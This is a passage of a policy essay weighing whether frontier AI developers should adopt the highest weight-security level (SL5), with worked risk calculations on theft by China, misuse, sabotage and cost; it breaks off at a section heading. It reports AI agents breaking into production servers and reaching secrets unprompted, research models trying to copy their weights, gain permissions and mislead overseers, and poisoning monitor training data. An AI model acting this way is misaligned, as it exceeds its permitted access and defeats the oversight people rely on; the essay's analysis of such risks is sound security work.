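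Ord also considers what happens if developers spend the extra computing power during training instead. His example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. DeepMind started with a model that judged moves without searching ahead, then improved its play by letting it search through possible continuations before each move. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the results of that search, and repeated the process with the improved model. Ord thinks a similar loop might produce explosive growth in the abilities of language models.

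That would make weights much more valuable to steal, because they would contain the results of an enormous amount of computation that the thief would not have to repeat. If the model could also do AI research, the thief could continue the loop, though more slowly than a developer with more chips. At first, *s* would be close to 1 because nobody else would have anything comparable. The lead argument is therefore strongest for unreleased models that can automate AI research, and weak for a model that millions of people already use.

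### Whether the developer would slow down

American developers have given some evidence that they would use a lead for safety. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Amodei said in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that Anthropic had earlier held back its first Claude model for about six months. Holding back a release sacrifices less than slowing research, but it still gives rivals an opportunity.

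In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. He also insisted that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Someone who believes both things will slow down while the lead over China lasts and speed up when it disappears, as the lead argument predicts.

There are good reasons to doubt that a lead would be spent on safety, though. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether companies racing for market share and investors' money should be left to regulate themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. Politicians may not want a slowdown either. Qi (2026), in the state-run *Global Times* article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker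 Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because the United States would lose its edge over China. Chinese experts quoted in the article see both the call to slow down and the refusal of a moratorium as attempts to preserve American dominance.

A developer could also be eight months ahead of China but level with an American competitor, in which case it would give up first place as soon as it slowed down. In Gan's model of three racing companies, if one slows to the pace the three would choose jointly, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction they would get by all slowing down. Companies could solve this with a binding agreement, but the White House accord of September 2026 provides for safety audits without limiting speed. A fair guess for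 *u* is therefore one quarter, rising to a half or more if the government made every American company slow down.

The effect of theft also depends on how much time the safety work needs. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 per cent. Developers could meet demands that small with almost no lead, so theft would make little difference. Amodei wants a year or two, which is longer than the whole lead, so protecting the lead would not provide enough time. If a theft cuts the lead from eight months to two, it matters most for safety work that takes between two and eight months.

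### What a month is worth

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 race model is an early source of the idea that a strong reward for arriving first makes competitors less careful. Gan adds time to this idea, so that a month can be given a value.

Gan's model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At each moment the rate at which catastrophes occur, or hazard, is

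[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) · *Ḟ*] · e<sup>−*S*</sup>

where *F* is capability, *Ḟ* is how fast it is growing, and *S* is accumulated safety knowledge. The term with *h* is the danger of having a model this capable in use, and the term with *k* is the danger of training a more capable one. Slowing down means living with each dangerous model for longer, but also knowing more about safety when the next one arrives. In Gan's main case the extra knowledge matters much more. A year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds.

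Under a common rule, delaying by another month reduces the value of the companies' profits by only 0.25 per cent, because they receive them later. They keep slowing down until a further month would reduce the total hazard by no more than that, which extends the takeoff period to 69 months. A racing company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and a delay also lowers its chance of winning the market. It will accept another month only if that month cuts the total hazard by at least 8.3 per cent, so the race takes 18 months. The commercial prize accounts for about nine-tenths of that 8.3 per cent. Publishing all findings immediately would remove both reasons for hurrying and so return the takeoff period to 69 months.

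These timings are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan also assumes that each company keeps its research share fixed and that there are no foreign rivals. The value of an extra month also depends on safety research making progress. When Gan sets the rate of safety learning to zero, every extra month adds risk, so nobody has a reason to slow down and a longer lead would do nothing for safety.

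With a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, an extra month lowers the chance by about two percentage points. A common rule that could add at most 12 months would lower it from 75 to 47 per cent. With a 25 per cent chance at full speed, an extra month lowers it by about 1.3 points. The reduction per month is roughly proportional to the total hazard in these two cases. Extending the pattern to the 10 per cent risk in the earlier example gives a little over half a point, though Gan's calibration breaks down below about 12 per cent.

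If a theft shortens a developer's lead by six months, and the developer would have spent a quarter of that time on safety, it loses a month and a half of safety work. At 1.3 percentage points a month, *E* is about 0.02, and at half a point it is about 0.008. The 0.03 in the earlier example is high for a developer with a 10 per cent risk, because it implies that the developer would have spent more than five of the six months on safety.

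The formula also needs a small correction. The six months already allow for China's own progress, so multiplying *E* by *s* counts that progress twice. If we apply *s* only to accidents by the thief and to misuse, the net benefit becomes

*B* = Δ*p* · [*s* · (*A* + *M*) + *E*] − *C*

If the thief is exactly as careful as the developer and their failures are shared, *A* is zero. With the example's other values, the security then breaks even when *E* is 0.04. At 1.3 points per month of safety work, *E* reaches that level if the developer would have spent about three of the six lost months on safety. At a little over half a point, the developer would have to have spent about seven months, which is more than the theft removes. So the lead argument can justify extreme security without a careless thief, but only if the risk is high and the developer is much more willing to slow down than companies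 have been so far.

Even a smaller *E* reduces how careless the thief has to be for security to break even. In the shared-failure case, security breaks even at a safety gap of eight percentage points without the lead argument, and at about four with *E* at 0.02. The best guess for China's gap was five.

### Whether better security speeds up the race

The critics who expect better security to speed up the race are in effect arguing that *E* is negative. Jordan argues that if theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the others, so all of them would have a strong reason to race.

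Gan's model can be used to estimate how large this effect could be. In its baseline, the race takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If arriving first matters half as much for winning the market, the race takes 29 months and the chance falls to 49 per cent. If it matters twice as much, the race takes under 15 months and the chance rises to 81 per cent. The second case is the relevant one for security, because the baseline assumes a fast race among today's companies, whose security is already weak, and better security would make arriving first matter more. The six-point rise would cancel the benefit of about three months of slowing down.

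But protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service would probably not make arriving first twice as valuable. The prize Gan describes is commercial, and China could steal a model without taking many of the developer's customers, because it would need enough chips to serve them and American businesses would be unlikely to buy openly from a thief. This helps explain the $40 billion investment in OpenAI that puzzled Jordan. The investors may have expected to make their money back from sales before or despite a theft. Some may not have thought about theft at all.

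Companies are investing heavily despite weak security, which shows that the risk of theft does not stop them from racing. This is weaker evidence that better security would not make them race harder, since we have not seen the same companies with SL5. Still, if they invest billions of dollars despite the present risk, reducing that risk is unlikely to change their speed very much.

Governments may respond differently. A state that wants a military advantage loses much of that advantage if a rival steals its model, so security could make a state-funded race considerably more attractive. Security could also make a slowdown easier to justify. Johnson objects to a moratorium because China would catch up, but this objection is weaker if China cannot steal the latest model. Parrack would slow development to gain time to secure the companies against espionage.

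## Reasons for security that do not need a safety gap

A thief who runs a stolen model exactly as carefully as its developer can still use it to hurt people, lose it to someone else, or turn it into military power. Sabotage and a model copying itself out of a data centre are dangers even if no thief ever runs the model. All of these are reasons for security whatever the value of *g*, but they call for different security levels, and some give little support to the last step, from SL4 to SL5.

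### Misuse by criminals and terrorists

The misuse argument holds even when *g* is zero, because a thief's carefulness does not limit the harm they cause deliberately. A terrorist group with perfect control of a stolen model could use it to design a pathogen, and would probably get further than a group whose model kept misbehaving.

This reason mostly supports SL3, though, which should stop terrorists, criminal groups and insiders who want to publish the weights. It supports SL5 only if a highly capable state is involved. Such a state might cause mass harm itself, but the few states that can get past SL4 mostly have nuclear weapons already and have to fear retaliation. It is more likely that the state would lose its copy to people with less to fear.

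### Further leaks

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett thinks that if weights reach only a limited group, authorities might still stop them from spreading, but could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. The weights of the top open models are about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

Intelligence services lose secrets. RAND lists several American ones among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In 2017 hackers published attack tools taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and one of them helped the WannaCry ransomware infect 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Insiders have done similar damage. Robert Hanssen passed counterintelligence secrets to a hostile state while he was a senior FBI official. These cases are all American, but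 there is no obvious reason Chinese or Russian agencies would be immune.

Suppose the developer has a 5 per cent chance of losing the weights to criminals in a given year, and a state that has stolen them has a 25 per cent chance. The chance that criminals get the weights from at least one of them is 1 − 0.95 × 0.75, or about 29 per cent. Even if the state guarded its copy as well as the developer, the chance would nearly double, from 5 to 9.75 per cent. The argument therefore holds even if the thief is as good as the developer at security and at preventing accidents.

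The risk that a stolen model leaks to criminals does support SL5, since only a very capable state could have stolen the model from a company at SL4. However, such a state would have good reasons to guard its copy closely, because a leak would expose the theft and give away its advantage. A leak would also do less harm the later it came, because more criminals would already have a comparable open-weight model.

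### Power for a rival state

The US military already runs AI models on classified networks, and they reportedly help to identify and rank targets in live operations (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*). A rival that stole the weights of such a model could use it for the same purposes. The rival could also search its copy for inputs that make the model fail, then try them against the American systems that depend on it.

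The argument from national power doesn't require the rival to be careless. Only SL5 offers much hope of stopping China, so national power best fits the last step, up to SL5, of all the reasons that don't need a safety gap.

Protecting the weights may not preserve the advantage for long, though. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) describes 44 ways to steal the research ideas behind a model, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation or pick up from a glimpse of a screen. A state with those ideas and enough chips can train a similar model itself. The argument also depends on wanting the United States to stay ahead.

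### Sabotage

If China caught up with the United States, it would have much less reason to steal American weights. Thiergart argues that security would still matter because each side would have more reason to sabotage the other. Once AI systems do most AI research and progress is accelerating, a project that loses a few weeks to sabotage might never catch up. Covert damage could also make a project's models underperform for a long time before anyone noticed.

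Those are mostly losses of national power, but sabotage could also raise the developer's own risk of a catastrophe. For instance, an attacker could plant examples in the data used to train a monitoring system, so that the system ignores certain kinds of misbehaviour. A rival state trying to slow the project down might accidentally cause the developer to lose control of its AI, even though the state would not want that any more than the developer would.

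A company could meet RAND's benchmark for SL5 and still be vulnerable to poisoned data, because RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is broader, and would require all outside data to stay in a separate staging area until automated tools and human reviewers had checked it for hidden attacks. But Thiergart and colleagues accept that the best available checks are not good enough against sophisticated adversaries. Limits on outgoing traffic don't help, because poisoned data comes in and can be small.

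Sabotage is thus a reason to protect against the most capable states, but not necessarily a reason for the measures that make up SL5 today. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to deter reckless projects, so for them, making sabotage harder could even be a drawback.

### Keeping the model in

OpenAI's agents showed in their July breakout that models can get through defences from the inside. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets. A model trying to escape could use the same skills, though these agents were not trying to copy their own weights.

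Pistillo and colleagues argue that organisations should treat AI models as possible insider threats. In research settings, models have tried to copy out their weights, secretly gain extra permissions and mislead the people overseeing them. Pistillo and colleagues accept that this doesn't show how models will behave in normal use. They recommend adapting measures governments already apply to staff with access to secrets, such as continuous monitoring and clear grounds for withdrawing access.

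Two sources support the reply that defences built for one purpose also serve others. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's code of practice for the most powerful models asks companies to guard against outside thieves, insiders and models that copy themselves. Thiergart and colleagues say that the measures needed against misaligned AI "substantially overlap" with those needed against states, though they leave AI-specific measures to a later version.

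Measures that contain a model only partly overlap with measures that prevent theft. An isolated network and a cap on outgoing data would obstruct a model as well as a spy, but SL5's shielding against electromagnetic eavesdropping and protection for executives would do little to contain a model. RAND already puts isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data at SL4. Containment is therefore a reason to adopt particular measures from SL4 and SL5, and a company could adopt those without the rest. Thiergart also thinks that no system could hold a superintelligence indefinitely, so even the best containment would only delay an escape.

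### Making an agreement hold

A government that agrees to stop developing AI has to trust that its rivals have stopped too. It can't if one of them might steal the latest model and continue developing it, even carefully. People can want such an agreement for reasons other than preventing accidents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) mentions misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability.

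Barnett explains that control becomes much harder once a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which inspectors have some chance of finding, but running it takes only a few chips in a single cluster. Deletion is also hard to verify, because training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, as well as saved versions from earlier stages, and nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. The developer might also secretly keep one. Barnett therefore recommends monitoring for weight theft as soon as such a model exists, and warns that someone may have taken a copy before the monitoring began.

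*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that monitoring a model's use only works if it covers every running copy. One promising approach is to keep the weights in a few data centres under extremely strong security, including against insiders. The other side must be able to check that security.

SL5 alone doesn't meet that condition. A company at SL5 could still hand a copy to its own government, and its secrecy might keep out the foreign inspectors an agreement needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) leaves open whether security could do harm by restricting what other countries can see. Another approach, listed in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), is to build models that run only on particular hardware, so a leaked copy would be hard to use.

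An agreement is a strong reason for SL5 if it comes after someone has trained a dangerous model, because the parties would include the states best able to steal that model. It is a weaker reason if governments act earlier. Barnett would prefer to stop before anyone trains such a model and let people keep using the safer models that already exist, and the theft of one of those would not undermine the agreement.

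### What the step from SL4 to SL5 adds

A company at SL4 should already be able to stop criminals and most states. For an American company, the states it might not stop are mainly China and Russia, and the safety gap is most disputed for China. Misuse by criminals is the least disputed reason for security, but it applies mainly at the lower security levels.

SL4 would not reliably keep China out, because a state can try repeatedly. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, 15 independent attempts would have a 26 per cent chance of at least one success. A state could also make the company one of its few top priorities.

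In the earlier example, extra security reduced the probability of theft by 0.40. Suppose this is the full effect of going from SL3 to SL5 against China, with 0.15 from the step to SL4 and 0.25 from the step to SL5. We can then estimate how much each reason contributes to the value of the last step. As before, *s* is 0.5, the misuse term *M* is 0.02, and the loss from a shorter lead is 0.008 for a developer with a 10 per cent risk. *M* includes 0.005 from misuse by the state itself and 0.015 from a one-in-four chance of a leak to people whose misuse would add 0.06.

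The other values are invented:

- **Agreement:** there is a 10 per cent chance that one is in force, and a theft would add five percentage points of risk by breaking it. The sum leaves out *s* because the agreement would also block most other ways of getting a comparable model.
- **Sabotage:** SL5 makes successful sabotage ten points less likely, and each success would add two points to the developer's risk.
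- **Containment:** SL5 reduces the developer's own risk from 10 to 9.7 per cent.
- **Rival power:** the US government considers China's gain from a theft as bad as five points of catastrophe risk.

| Reason | Calculation | Value of the last step, in percentage points | Needs a safety gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by the state itself | 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.005 | 0.06 | No |
| Leak from the state to others | 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.015 | 0.19 | No |
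| Shorter lead | 0.25 × 0.008 | 0.20 | No |
| Broken agreement | 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.05 | 0.13 | No |
| Sabotage | 0.10 × 0.02 | 0.20 | No |
| Containment | 0.10 − 0.097 | 0.30 | No |
| Accidents, if *t* is 0.15 and failures are shared | 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.05 | 0.63 | Yes |
| Rival power, for the US government | 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.05 | 0.63 | No |

For someone who doesn't mind which country leads, the reasons that don't depend on a safety gap add up to about 1.1 points. Including the best guess for China's gap raises the total to 1.7. If the drawbacks of the last step come to less than 1.1 points, it is worth taking even if China would be as careful as the developer. If they come to between 1.1 and 1.7 points, the decision depends on the safety gap. The US government could justify drawbacks of up to 1.7 points without a gap and 2.3 with one.

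No single reason that doesn't depend on the safety gap adds much to the impartial total, so rejecting two or three of them can make a large difference. Containment is the most open to challenge. If the company could get the same benefit by isolating its network at SL4, the total without a safety gap would fall from 1.1 points to about 0.8.

If the two sides' failures are independent, however, accidents are a reason for security even without a safety gap. An equally careful thief would add 0.09 to the risk of catastrophe, and the last step would gain another 1.1 points. Someone who expects each new holder of the weights to make separate mistakes can therefore support SL5 without believing that China is careless.

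Misuse is a stronger reason for the previous step, to SL4, than for the last one. SL4 should keep out states such as North Korea, which might sell the weights or guard them badly. If SL4 makes theft by such states 20 percentage points less likely, and each theft would add four points of misuse risk, then SL4 lowers risk by 0.20 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.4 points. That is more than the 0.25 points that misuse and further leaks contribute to the benefit of the last step. The 0.4 points also exclude the benefit of preventing thefts by China.

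### Stronger attackers

This calculation assumes that weaker attackers can't get past SL4. They may become able to as AI gets better at finding software flaws. In May 2025 Thiergart called the use of OpenAI's o3 model to discover an unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system a new milestone. A little over a year later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's production servers without anyone telling them to. Pistillo and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, co-written by Ladish, on language models that hack into computers and replicate themselves without human help. In September Anthropic warned that lone operators can now run state-level campaigns.

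If criminal groups can buy skills that once belonged to intelligence services, SL5 starts to protect against criminals too. Suppose it then reduces the chance of theft by ten points for less capable states and by five points for criminals, whose direct misuse of the weights would add 0.06. The reduction for states is worth 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.04, or 0.2 points, and the reduction for criminals 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.06, or 0.15 points. The value of the last step without a safety gap would rise from 1.1 to about 1.4 points, and more of it would come from thieves whose intentions hardly anyone disputes.

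But SL5 also defends against insiders and tampered hardware. An AI that finds software flaws does not give a gang an employee inside the company or a way to tamper with chips before delivery. The 2026 attacks also provide little evidence about how well SL4 would hold, because Hugging Face's servers were not storing frontier weights under SL4 protection.

Defenders can use the same tools to find and fix flaws first. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, experts ranked research on AI that writes more secure code fifth in importance. The strongest states will also improve. The NSA reportedly already uses unreleased AI models to look for exploitable weaknesses, and China's services have strong reasons to do the same. SL5 might then stop fewer of these states' operations than the example assumes, while becoming more useful against all other attackers.

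## What the highest level of security costs

In the last section's example, moving from SL4 to SL5 cut catastrophe risk by about 1.1 percentage points if China is as careful as the developer, and by 1.7 if it is somewhat less careful. Those figures leave out the downsides of SL5, which takes money and years of preparation and slows research. Some of that research is the developer's own safety work, so SL5 could raise *d*, the developer's risk.

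### Working under SL5

Under the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, people would use the protected network from shielded, normally windowless rooms where nobody may bring a phone, camera or microphone. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and anyone below the highest of the five vetting levels would need a top-level colleague with them throughout. Vetting would start with a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and the company would repeat it every 13 to 18 months. According to Thiergart, the government process itself is too slow for the industry, and many of the technical staff are not US citizens.

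RAND's measures for SL5 limit software to what the company writes itself or gets from an extremely reliable source. This is a huge job, because a leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines, according to Nevo's 2025 policy proposal, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. In-house replacements for popular public tools may also have more undiscovered flaws, because fewer people have used them, and every engineer hired to write them could plant one.

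The limits on outgoing data are severe. As an example for SL4 and above, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a protected site each year to 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 500 words of plain text a second shared among everyone using the site. In 2025, Thiergart left open whether a company at SL5 could keep serving a model to users at all.

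Some of the necessary hardware does not exist. RAND wants a device for running AI models that is similar to a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses secret keys without revealing them. Thiergart and colleagues want chips that can stop the computer they are attached to from reading their memory, even if an attacker controls that computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for this. Customers have to ask for such features while a chip is being designed, years before they can buy it.

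### Published estimates

| What is estimated | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Building full-scale SL5 data centres | Tens of billions of dollars | Nevo |
| One company's spending on SL5 | A third of its budget | Ladish, as a guess |
| Research and development | Possibly five years, from 2024 | Summary of Ladish's talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* |
| National programme to make SL5 available | Two to three years, from 2025 | Nevo |
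| Switching SL5 on | Six months, with the option ready by 2028 or 2029 | Thiergart and colleagues, as a goal |
| Lost research speed | No measurement; 10 and 50 per cent as hypothetical figures | Situational Awareness; Brundage |

The time estimates agree fairly well, all ending between 2027 and 2029. The cost is harder to interpret. Nevo's figure is for data centres that the government would own and has no breakdown, so we can't tell how much of it is the extra cost of security and how much any data centre of that size would cost. The draft standard has no cost estimate. None of these figures includes the possible harm from a faster race or from concentrating power in a government.

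The biggest gap in the evidence is how much this level of security would slow research. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures likely to hurt productivity and collaboration, and their estimates of that harm varied widely. Thiergart expects that dividing staff into sealed-off groups, as secret government programmes do, would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". RAND's 2026 report on protecting research ideas says that protecting ideas probably conflicts with productivity more than protecting weights does. At the report's top security level, no researcher could work in more than one sealed-off group, and some staff might have to live on site.

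### How security slows safety research

Strict security slows safety research mainly by limiting access to the newest models. Researchers don't yet have a general theory of how to make AI safe, so much of their work is experimenting on the most capable model available. They train it in different ways to see how it responds, or look for weaknesses in the monitoring meant to catch it misbehaving. But each person or AI agent with broad access is another route to the weights. Even at SL3, RAND would let only 100 people run flexible experiments through an interface that limits output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make copies. Safety researchers would have to compete with everyone else for those places.

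Those who get access then have to wait for approvals. RAND's SL3 measures already require a security review before any sensitive action, which may cause a significant delay. At SL5, Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding in the weight enclaves and require the company to test and sign all code before it runs there. This would be a particular problem for researchers who study a model's internal workings (interpretability), because they need direct access to the weights. These researchers often try something, look at the result and change the code, so if each change had to be tested and signed, someone who used to test ten ideas in a day might manage one.

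The researchers may then be unable to take their results out. If recording a model's internal activity takes two megabytes per token, the records for 50,000 tokens, or roughly 37,500 words, would use up the year's allowance for a two-terabyte model under RAND's example limit. The researchers could analyse the data inside the enclave instead, but only with approved tools. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving bandwidth by removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Safety staff use that reasoning to spot misbehaviour, so their monitoring would have to run inside the enclave too.

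Finally, researchers would have fewer colleagues to discuss ideas with and see fewer results from other teams. They might also be unable to use the newest model as an assistant if the company does not yet trust it. That restriction will hinder them more as models become better at research.

Capability researchers would face most of the same obstacles. If both kinds of research slowed equally, the developer would reach each dangerous capability later but with about the same amount of safety work done, so *d* would hardly change. The danger is that safety research would slow more. The draft standard gives some reason to expect this, because it would let a model's own research experiments run outside the enclaves with less human review, mainly so that companies can automate AI research, while interpretability work would have to stay inside. However, training runs would also have to stay inside,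 and safety researchers could still work freely on weaker models.

### Outside evaluators

Security would restrict outside evaluators more than employees. RAND would give no third-party service access to the weights at SL3, and it warns that attackers could use auditors' logins to get into a company's network. For sufficiently capable models, RAND would also forbid any access that bypasses the usual monitoring and blocking of dangerous queries. Evaluators often need such access to find out what a model can do without its safeguards.

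To test an isolated model at SL5, evaluators would have to travel to the site and work under escort. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to vet people who are not US citizens, which could be a problem for the UK AI Security Institute.

These difficulties need not exclude outsiders completely. RAND wants elite external teams to attack a company's defences, with access to its code and with employee credentials. A company could admit safety evaluators on similar terms if it accepted a slightly higher risk of a leak. Without outside evaluators, mistakes in its safety work might last longer. METR, for example, based its doubts about Anthropic's monitoring partly on material that the public never saw.

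### The effect on the safety gap

Gan's model can give a rough idea of how much a slowdown in safety research would matter. In that model, companies race for 18 months. If security cuts capability research to 90 per cent of its normal speed, the race takes 20 months. If it also cuts safety research to 80 per cent, those 20 months contain only 16 months' worth of safety work, two fewer than before. For a developer with a 10 per cent risk, each month of safety work lowers the risk by a little over half a percentage point, so losing two months would raise *d* from 0.10 to about 0.11.

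We can add this to the worked example by letting Δ*d* be the rise in the developer's risk and using *C* only for money and delay. Leaving aside thefts that succeed despite the extra security, the net benefit becomes

*B* = Δ*p* · *s* · (*A* + *E* + *M*) − *C* − Δ*d*

With the best guess for China, *t* = 0.15, and shared failures, the security exactly broke even before this change. Now *B* is 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02) − 0.02 − 0.01, or −0.01. The safety gap has also shrunk, from five percentage points to four, but most of the fall in *B* comes directly from the higher *d*, an extra risk the developer bears whether or not anyone tries to steal the model.

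To break even again, *t* would have to be 0.20, which is ten points above the developer's original risk and double the gap required before. Because the security prevents only a fifth of the harm from theft, each point added to *d* raises the break-even value of *t* by five points. If failures are independent, the security is still worthwhile against China, although *B* falls from 0.017 to 0.007.

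Whether the gap narrows depends on which safety work suffers. If the developer builds worse monitoring, only the developer's risk rises, because a thief never had that monitoring. If the developer trains the model less safely, the thief also gets a more dangerous model, so both risks rise and the gap may stay the same.

A rise of one point would cancel nearly all of the 1.1 points that the last step, from SL4 to SL5, was worth without a safety gap. That would leave about 0.1 points to justify tens of billions of dollars. But the estimate depends heavily on how much each kind of research slows down. If safety research also ran at 90 per cent of its normal speed, no safety work would be lost. If it slowed less than capability research, the security would make the developer safer.

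### Ninety per cent of the speed

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepts that a company whose research is slowed 10 per cent by security restrictions may lose ground to its American competitors, so he wants all of them to accept the same restrictions. The country would then keep an advantage based on research at 90 per cent speed, which he thinks is clearly better than having everything stolen and keeping no advantage.

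This is persuasive if the slowdown really is about 10 per cent. A year of that would shorten the lead by 1.2 months. In the earlier estimate, a theft removed six months, so cutting the chance of theft by 0.40 saves 2.4 months on average. Security therefore protects more of the lead than it uses up, even without Aschenbrenner's assumption that everything would otherwise be stolen at once. But if the slowdown is above 20 per cent, security shortens the lead overall. At 50 per cent, a year of security would take six months off the lead, as much as the theft itself.

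Aschenbrenner also points to quantitative trading firms, which do well while guarding secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Their success is some evidence that secrecy and productivity can go together. But he uses the example to discuss ordinary commercial espionage, and he expects that defending against a state's full effort would take much harsher measures.

The 90 per cent reply doesn't need a safety gap to support keeping the American lead, since a careful thief would erase the lead too. But it doesn't answer the objection about safety research. Someone who cares only about accidents would still need a large safety gap to justify a rise in the developer's own risk, unless the developer spends much of the protected lead on safety. In the example with shared failures, the gap would have to be five points to offset the one-point rise, before counting money and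 delay.

His other reply is that building up protection against states gradually would slow research far less than imposing it all at once, on the verge of superintelligence. He expects the US government to demand this protection eventually. A developer without it would have to choose between carrying on, knowing that China could steal the result, and stopping while its lead shrank. Designing chips and putting up secure buildings takes years, which supports his argument. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the safety gap, but it assumes that somebody will eventually want SL5.

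Nevo argues that developing the tools and facilities does not itself slow AI research, so the United States could build them now and decide later whether to use them. That would mean spending the money early but not slowing research until a model was dangerous enough to justify it. However, safety researchers would then be discovering which of their tools no longer worked under the new procedures just as the models became most dangerous. Trying out the procedures on a few projects beforehand would help.

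### Protecting only the weights

Brundage takes the drawbacks of extreme security more seriously than Aschenbrenner does. A company could not survive a measure that halved its research speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. Requiring everyone at a frontier company to hold a security clearance is not viable either, because so many essential staff are not citizens. Brundage also warns that some extreme measures could destroy the advantage they were supposed to protect.

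Brundage thinks that protecting weights is feasible and, for some models, justified. Almost all uses of a model, including most research, can go through an interface that answers queries or fine-tunes the model without letting anyone copy it. This kind of arrangement already works for the private keys behind secure websites, which billions of people rely on but hardly anyone needs to handle directly. A company could also adjust the balance between security and convenience for each model.

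Brundage expects shared investment to bring the costs down. Governments and philanthropists could pay for open-source access software and for confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the data it is processing hidden from the rest of the machine, so that each company would have less to develop itself. Brundage admits that nobody will know how cheap weight security can become until people try.

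This is also the better reply to the objection about safety research. Researchers could still discuss ideas across teams, and most could still run experiments on the newest model. Interpretability research would remain difficult. According to RAND, existing interpretability software does not meet even the SL3 rules on interfaces, because it gives full access to the weights.

If the costs fall far enough, Brundage's reply holds even without a safety gap. In the worked example with shared failures, the shorter lead and misuse alone make the security worth 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.01. If shared investment halved *C* to 0.01 without harming safety research, the security would break even against a thief as careful as the developer.

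However, guarding only the weights would leave the research ideas easier to steal. That would make a substitute easier to get, which would lower *s*. If *s* fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the benefit without a safety gap would be only 0.005, and *C* would have to halve again.

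## The case for government-run or government-secured AI projects

Brundage wants the government to help pay for security tools, while Aschenbrenner wants something close to a government-run project. A government could also choose something in between. These options differ in cost and in how much theft they would prevent.

### Four degrees of state involvement

In the mildest option, companies stay in charge and the government provides what they lack, such as warnings about foreign spies, practice attacks by the NSA, or money for research on secure chips. The security playbook in the bill that Arnold supports is an example.

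Under mandatory standards, a company may not train or run a model above some level of capability until its security reaches a set level, such as SL4. In a protected consortium, several companies keep building separate models, but the state guards their facilities and vets their staff. Nevo's government-owned data centres could house such a consortium. A single national project merges the developers, so only one organisation trains frontier models.

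The consortium and the national project are both government-secured. Most arguments for state protection would support either one, but merging the developers has drawbacks that protecting them separately does not.

### What a state can do that a company can't

Situational Awareness cites a security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme, if it made them its top priority. The expert thought that getting the probability down to single digits would take "more or less, a government project". If "probably" means at least an even chance, a government project would reduce the probability of theft by 40 percentage points or more. The reduction in the worked example is similar, but it starts from SL3 rather than from the best security a company could achieve alone.

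Outsiders can't check this estimate, but Aschenbrenner gives sensible reasons for it. A government can investigate employees thoroughly, threaten leakers with prison, and guard a data centre like a military base. The NSA also knows far more than any company about how states attack. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's own security record is imperfect. But a state with enough trained people could use these powers to protect three companies rather than only a single project, so the expert's estimate supports a consortium about as well as a merger.

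Another argument for intervention is that several organisations may reach the frontier. Suppose one company reaches SL5 and nobody can steal its model. Its competitors may be less than a year behind, and some of them will have weaker security. Once they have comparable models, thieves can take one of those instead, and after a few more thefts or sales a terrorist group might have a copy. The first company's security would only delay this. A company can't order its competitors to stop, but a government can, either by starting its own project or by backing one company and forbidding the others to go further.

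Like the argument about further leaks, this one holds even if the thief is careful, but it doesn't show that a state project is necessary. The government could instead bar companies from passing a certain level of capability until their security was good enough. The US government also can't stop Chinese developers, who are about eight months behind. Without an international agreement, an American project would also only gain time.

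### How merging projects affects theft

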